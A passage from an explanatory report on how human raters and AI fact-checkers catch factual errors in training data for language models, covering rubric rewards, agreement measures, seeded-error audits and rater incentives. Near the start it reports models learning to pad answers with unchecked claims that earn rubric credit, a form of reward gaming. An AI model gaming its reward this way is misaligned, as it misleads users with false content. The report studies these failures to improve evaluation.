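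The contents of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the weight, while those about verified correctness or things to avoid made up 8.6%. In HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. A specialist can list the facts a good answer needs, but nobody can list every false statement it might contain. An extra claim can therefore earn credit if it matches a criterion, and usually isn't penalized if it is false. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

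Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and they ran each setup only once. Their judges were models, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The obvious next experiment is to give correctness more weight and see whether false claims decrease.

Later work in 2026 tries to make the scores harder to exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high scores for empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing, and revises the criteria in response to such errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. It also describes a method that leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the model never optimises for the same rubric twice. This should make particular criteria harder to game, but it can't penalise a false claim that no criterion covers.

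### AI fact-checkers and critics

A model can also check facts itself or help a rater check them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checker built at Google DeepMind that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

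They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Other people, recruited online for general competence rather than fact-checking skill, judged the same sentences.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI fact-checker, with people judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
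| The same, with people also seeing the evidence it had found | 91.3% |

The AI fact-checker was unsure of 280 sentences, meaning that no more than 62% of its runs agreed. It was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for people. The combined method saves a lot of human work because people judge only about 15% of the sentences, but the company has to pay for 50 runs on every sentence.

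The figures imply that the AI fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was sure of. Nobody reviews these errors, which make up about three quarters of those left in the best version. The fact-checker's confidence measures whether its runs agree, and they can agree on the same mistake. It would catch a wrong dose in A if most runs found the right one, and a person would get a chance to catch it if the runs disagreed. If all the runs relied on a popular but mistaken page, the wrong dose would pass.

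How much an AI fact-checker helps people depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on sentences the AI fact-checker was unsure of. Search results with selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and none of the others produced a clear improvement. When the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only this evidence did better than those without help (79.3% against 71.3%), and when it was wrong, they did no worse.

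Adding the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than they would have alone. In 2023, Si and colleagues found that people deferred to ChatGPT's explanations in the same way. Showing people one argument for the sentence's accuracy and one against it stopped them from deferring, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right.

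These results may not last as raters gain experience. In a later round, people from the same pool were more practised and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. The quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered it. A company would have to keep testing whether its assistant still helps.

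AI critics, which point out flaws instead of giving a verdict, can also invent errors. Jain and colleagues write that CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI described in 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between thoroughness and invented errors, so a critic that misses fewer flaws may wrongly fault more answers. If a critic reported a false error in B and the rater believed it, B would lose despite being the only fully correct answer. A guideline could require the critic to quote a source for every alleged error, and the rater to open that source before lowering a score.

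Models without a search tool do much worse at some of these judgments. Pugachev and colleagues tested eight models on Russian comparisons where all three annotators had agreed. For factuality, the best model scored 56.3 out of 100 on macro F1, which counts each of the four labels equally. Every model changed at least 35% of its factuality verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. These were mostly small models judging Russian text, so current frontier models would probably do better, but anyone using a model as a rater can easily run the same swap test.

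### Putting accuracy and helpfulness back together

Checking facts separately affects the model only if the results are used in training. WebGPT's contractors could record other annotations for each pair of answers, but OpenAI trained only on their final comparison. A developer therefore needs a rule for combining the accuracy result with the helpfulness rating. The rule shouldn't average the two, because an answer's good structure could then offset a dangerous dose it recommends.

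One option is to let a confirmed serious error decide the comparison and leave everything else to the helpfulness rating. The checker records the worst error she can confirm with a source and whether it is serious or minor. She also records any important claims she could not settle, so that nobody mistakes an unchecked answer for a correct one.

| Result of the fact-check | What the developer does with the pair |
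|---|---|
| One answer has a serious error | Records the other as better, whatever the helpfulness ratings |
| Both have serious errors | Leaves the pair out, or has someone correct one answer and compares again |
| Only minor errors | Uses the helpfulness preference, but lets accuracy settle close calls |
| A claim that could be serious is still unsettled | Holds the pair back for a specialist |

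If response A gets the dose wrong, response B wins, but if A gets a film's release year wrong, it can still win by being clearly more helpful. The rule applies only to confirmed errors because otherwise a false alarm about B would be enough to reject it.

It works less well if the other answer is a refusal, because the first row would then teach the model to refuse questions about doses. The developer could instead have someone correct only the dose in A, then record the corrected version as better than the original. The two versions have the same structure and tone, so the dose is the only difference the reward model can learn from. Gunjal and colleagues used a similar method to test judges, pairing answers that practitioners had approved with versions altered by controlled edits. Correcting an answer takes more work than comparing two, so it makes most sense for serious errors in otherwise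 good answers.

Test results should also report factual errors separately from helpfulness. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies. Suppose a dangerous dose lowers an answer's score from 4.5 to 1. If the share of such answers rises from 1% to 3%, the average falls by only 0.07 points, and a slightly friendlier tone could hide the drop.

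A company can avoid this by reporting the rate of serious errors next to the average helpfulness score, and by refusing to release a version that raises the rate, however much users like it. It also has to check every version equally thoroughly, because if checkers do less work, they find fewer errors and the reported rate falls even though the answers are no better.

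## Testing whether raters catch errors

A company can measure how many errors its raters catch by planting errors in answers and counting how many the raters flag. That count means little if the raters have misunderstood the guideline, so the company trains and tests them first.

### Training, testing and piloting

Ariel and Laban (2026) describe a rating procedure in enough detail to copy in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They study goal displacement, a fault in which a chatbot offers comfort in place of the help the user asked for. For example, if someone who has just lost their job asks what to do first, a displaced answer would recommend taking time to process the news and leaning on friends, rather than filing for unemployment benefit today.

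Raters score each answer from 0 to 3 on how far it advances the user's goal, whether it addresses any fact that makes the goal unworkable, and how much it replaces substance with reassurance. For the last criterion, they ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge what remains.

Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 answers themselves, then hired two lay raters through the recruitment site Prolific to see whether other people could apply the rubric to 191 of them. The lay raters received the anchors and four worked examples, and took a comprehension check before they started. If a guideline requires raters to check facts, the comprehension check should test that too. For example, it could include an answer about lisinopril and a question about which claims the rater would look up.

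Passing a test doesn't guarantee good work afterwards. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that the quality of crowdworkers' annotations varied even after a qualification task. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reported inattentiveness among its 41 crowdworkers and discarded the work of 23. Companies therefore need to keep testing raters during the project. One way is to repeat some items, as in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), where annotators gave the same score both times in 82% of cases.

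A pilot tests the guideline as well as the raters. Ariel and Laban's manual has both raters score the same ten answers independently, then discuss every gap of two points or more. One such answer gave advice that ignored a medical constraint. The author with clinical training gave it 0 for advancing the goal because following it could cause harm, while the other, a behavioural scientist, gave it 2 because it contained steps the user could take. They added a rule that advice ignoring such a constraint earns at most 1, which reduced the gap to one point. They made changes like this before the main scoring began, so every published score follows the same rules.

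Under the manual, raters score alone during the main work. They score batches of up to 20 answers, with a ten-minute break after each batch, and no more than 60 answers a day. If two scores differ by two points or more, the raters read each other's reasons and agree on a final score. The company should also keep the original scores, since the agreed score doesn't show who spotted a problem. For larger projects with crowdworkers, Ariel and Laban recommend giving at least 20% of the answers to more than one rater.

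Reviewing these shared answers shows where the guideline still needs work. *What About Emotions?* (2025), a study of app reviews, set a minimum level of agreement for every pair of annotators in each round and held meetings after each batch to discuss recurring disagreements. Late in the project, it changed the guideline as little as possible to keep new labels consistent with old ones.

### Measuring agreement

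Raters who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Ariel and Laban also asked their lay raters, without reference to the rubric, whether the chatbot had put being nice ahead of being useful. One rater said yes for 52 of the 191 answers and the other for 51, and they agreed on 172, or 90%. If both had said yes that often at random, they would have agreed on about 61%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.75.

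On a graded scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 matters less than one between 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores for the same answer. D_chance is the average squared gap when each of one rater's scores is paired with each of the other's. In the table, two raters score six answers from 1 to 5, and Answer A contains the false claim.

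| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2, if she misses the false claim | Rater 2, if she catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both raters miss the claim, they differ by one point on two answers, so D_observed is 2/6, or 0.33. D_chance, averaged over all 36 pairings, is 5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.33/5, or 0.93. Unweighted kappa would be 0.57, because it treats a one-point gap as complete disagreement.

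Ariel and Laban's lay raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.89 on advancing the goal, 0.89 on dealing with constraints and 0.79 on displacement. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". Ariel and Laban agreed about as well with each other, but they give that result less weight because they wrote the rubric together. The lay raters' result is better evidence that anchors, examples and a comprehension check can teach people new to a rubric to apply it consistently.

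Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed on 75% of one set of 40 items, but kappa was only 0.34 because most answers were "False", which made chance agreement high. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting kappa with the percentage of agreement and a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, such as Gwet's AC1.

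For factual errors, however, the low kappa may be the more informative number. Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 answers, and they overlap on only one. They agree on 92 answers and AC1 is 0.91, but kappa is 0.16. The high figures come almost entirely from answers that neither rater flagged. A company looking for errors should also report how many answers both raters flagged.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

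Suppose Rater 2 catches the false claim in A and gives it a 1. D_observed rises to 3, D_chance is still 5, and weighted kappa falls from 0.93 to 0.40. The ratings have become more accurate, but a manager who looked only at kappa would conclude they had got worse.

Ariel and Laban's rubric deliberately leaves factual accuracy out of its scores. A confident, detailed answer that addresses the question can earn a 2 or 3 for advancing the goal even if it is wrong, and the rater records the error in a separate note. Two raters could follow the manual exactly and agree perfectly while giving full marks to an answer that states the wrong dose of lisinopril. The lay raters had an estimated six hours for 191 answers, or less than two minutes per answer, which left little time to look anything up. Ariel and Laban recommend using their benchmark alongside separate tests of factuality and safety.

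A rubric that scores correctness can have the same problem. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset of pointwise scores that came before Nvidia's preference datasets. At first, agreement between raters on correctness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.472. It rose to 0.715 after Nvidia and its contractor clarified the guideline, reviewed the work, discarded outlying ratings and removed raters they did not trust. It reached 0.793 after Nvidia also dropped samples on which raters still disagreed widely about helpfulness. Nvidia and the contractor together excluded about half of the ratings.

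Clearer instructions probably improved some of those ratings, but removing disagreements raises kappa whether or not the remaining ratings are right. One reason for distrusting a rater was consistent disagreement with the others. A pharmacist among generalists could consistently disagree with them on questions about medicines. Before removing a rater for disagreeing, a company should have a specialist check some of the answers on which she disagreed with everyone else.

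Correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 also had a correlation of 0.94. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all answers are coherent. But the correlation would also be high if raters' overall impressions of an answer influenced both scores, an effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected. Raters could then agree on correctness without checking it.

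### Planting errors

A seeded-error audit tests whether raters notice mistakes planted in the answers they review. A specialist checks some real answers and corrects any errors. Someone then copies each answer and introduces one error, such as a wrong dose of lisinopril, keeping the tone and length the same. The company mixes both versions into raters' ordinary work without telling them which are which. Afterward, it removes the altered answers from the training data or records the correct version as better.

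Suppose raters flag 60 of 200 planted errors. The detection rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points. The true rate for errors like these is therefore probably between 24% and 36%. The 30% is only an illustration, but it is in the range that Biro and colleagues found for physicians reviewing patient messages.

The company should also break the result down by type of error, since raters might catch most contradictions and almost no omissions. With 25 errors of each of eight types, though, a 30% detection rate for one type would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A company mainly worried about doses should plant many more wrong doses.

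The unaltered answers are included to measure false alarms. A rater who flagged 30% of all answers at random would also have a detection rate of 30%, but she would wrongly flag 30% of the correct answers too. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on medical physics calculations, reports an automated check that caught 37% of 150 planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of 150 correct results. About 88% of its flags would be right when half the results contain errors, but that share would fall to about 7% if only 1% of results did.

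A rater can also find an error without penalising it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders marked seven copies of a project, each with a different planted error. The unchanged version scored 95%, and only invented data substantially lowered the mark, even though another copy's headline finding contradicted the actual result. An audit of human raters should therefore record both the errors they flag and the scores they give.

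If raters only compare answers, the company can show them the correct and altered versions side by side. A rater who misses the error has no good reason to prefer either version, so she should pick the correct one about half the time. If a share d of raters catch the error and always prefer the correct version, the share who choose it is

d + (1 − d)/2

If raters detect 30% of errors and guess on the remaining pairs, they will pick the correct version about 65% of the time. Unless the company corrects for guessing, it might mistake 65% for the detection rate. Seeing the two versions together also makes the difference easy to find, so raters probably do better on this test than they would on ordinary pairs.

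Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers drawn from databases. For the types of error that a model had to judge, the system held back 70–90% of answers with planted errors but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced. Even the 70–90% overstates how well the system detected errors, because it also held back at least a third of the unaltered answers. Human raters may differ, but a company can check how often they miss real errors by having specialists review a sample of answers the raters have already judged.

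### Combining several raters

Suppose three raters judge each answer independently. Each catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. A majority catches an error if exactly two raters flag it or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The probability that at least one rater flags it is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The table also shows these rates applied to 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain an error.

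| Rule | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Right and wrong flags in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 10% | 30 right, 90 wrong |
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% | 22 right, 25 wrong |
| Any of three | 66% | 27% | 66 right, 244 wrong |

A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single rater here because each rater's detection rate is below 50%. Reviewing every answer that any rater flags more than doubles the number of errors found, but it means reviewing 310 answers to find 66 errors. That may be worthwhile for claims about doses, as long as the reviewer checks the claim before anyone lowers the score.

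The choice of rule can also change a published result. Ariel and Laban counted 7.2% of answers as displaced when they required both of their own scores to show displacement, and 15.5% when either score was enough.

The calculation assumes that raters miss errors independently. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a third of the errors are contradictions or mistakes about well-known facts, which raters catch 80% of the time, and they catch the rest only 5% of the time. The average detection rate is still 30%, but extra raters help much less.

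| How the misses are related | Majority of three | Any of three | Planted errors all three miss, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22% | 66% | 69 |
| Some errors easy, most hard | 30% | 43% | 115 |
| All raters catch and miss the same errors | 30% | 30% | 140 |

The number of errors that all three raters miss is easy to count in an audit. If it is well above 69, more raters of the same kind won't help much. The company would do better to add someone with different knowledge or give the raters more time to search. Even when the misses are independent on average, all the raters may still miss a particular class of error.

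### What can distort the result

The audit has to take place under normal working conditions. In the earlier example, a rater with time to check two of A's fifteen claims had an 11% chance of catching its error, while one who checked them all had an 80% chance. If a company suspends its time targets during the audit, it could measure a catch rate near 80% and then train on ratings from people who have only an 11% chance of catching the error.

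Pay per task can give raters a reason to skip careful searches. A rater who earns $0.70 for a three-minute task makes $14 an hour. If a careful search doubles the time, she makes $7 an hour. Paying her by the hour during an audit removes this incentive, so the audit may overstate how many errors she normally catches.

Guideline changes make results hard to interpret. If raters catch 45% of planted errors under one version and 15% under the next, pooling equal numbers of planted errors from each gives 30%, which is not accurate for either version. Contradictory guidelines can also make a rater who follows them look careless. If one page requires raters to flag every false statement and another lets them ignore unimportant dates, a rater who doesn't flag a wrong date may have noticed it and followed the second page. The company should record which version each rater used and ask a few raters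 why they did not flag an error.

If raters use AI, the audit may measure the AI's detection rate instead of theirs. Three raters who consult the same chatbot are likely to miss the same errors and still agree closely with each other. In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media on OpenAI contractors dismissed for using AI. He quotes one contractor who saw people using it "all the time" and said it was practically the only thing that got anyone removed quickly. Another shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

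The people who review these contractors are not allowed to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because their instructions describe such tools as unreliable. They look for signs such as very fast work, repetitive wording and AI-style punctuation, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, in case the contractor learns what to hide. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

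Avoiding AI detectors is sensible if a false result could cost someone their job, but reviewers can make false accusations too. Some people write repetitively, and an expert may work quickly. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest contractor to answer the charge. A company could test its reviewers on justifications known to come from people or from AI, then count the missed cases and the false accusations.

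An audit can also expose raters who aren't trying to choose the better answer. Cox's source who chose answers at random would pick the correct version of a matched pair about half the time, and a rater who deliberately chose the worse answer would pick it far less often. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a contractor who did the latter doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. That depends on how many of them see the same answers, and in most InstructGPT comparisons, only one contractor saw the answers.

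### What a published dataset should disclose

Developers who use someone else's preference data usually can't audit the raters, so they depend on its documentation. The table applies a short checklist to HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia.

| What to look for | What Nvidia discloses about collecting the ratings |
|---|---|
| Checking duties, including which claims need a source | The full guideline. Raters may search the web, but must leave fact-checking links out of their written reasons |
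| Time per task, time targets and method of pay | No time per task; pay varies by project, skill and location |
| Raters' expertise | A relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages |
| Agreement before and after filtering | 0.89 after removing outliers and pairs with wide disagreement |
| Detection rate and false alarms, by type of error | None |
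| Rules on AI use and how the company enforces them | A ban, with measures by both contracting firms to prevent AI use |

The documentation clearly describes who the raters were and what they were supposed to do. It gives much less information about how often they searched or which errors they caught, and the missing links make that hard to reconstruct. A developer could still ask specialists to find pairs in which only one answer contains a serious error. If raters preferred the faulty answer about as often as the other one, training on their choices would do little to discourage such errors.
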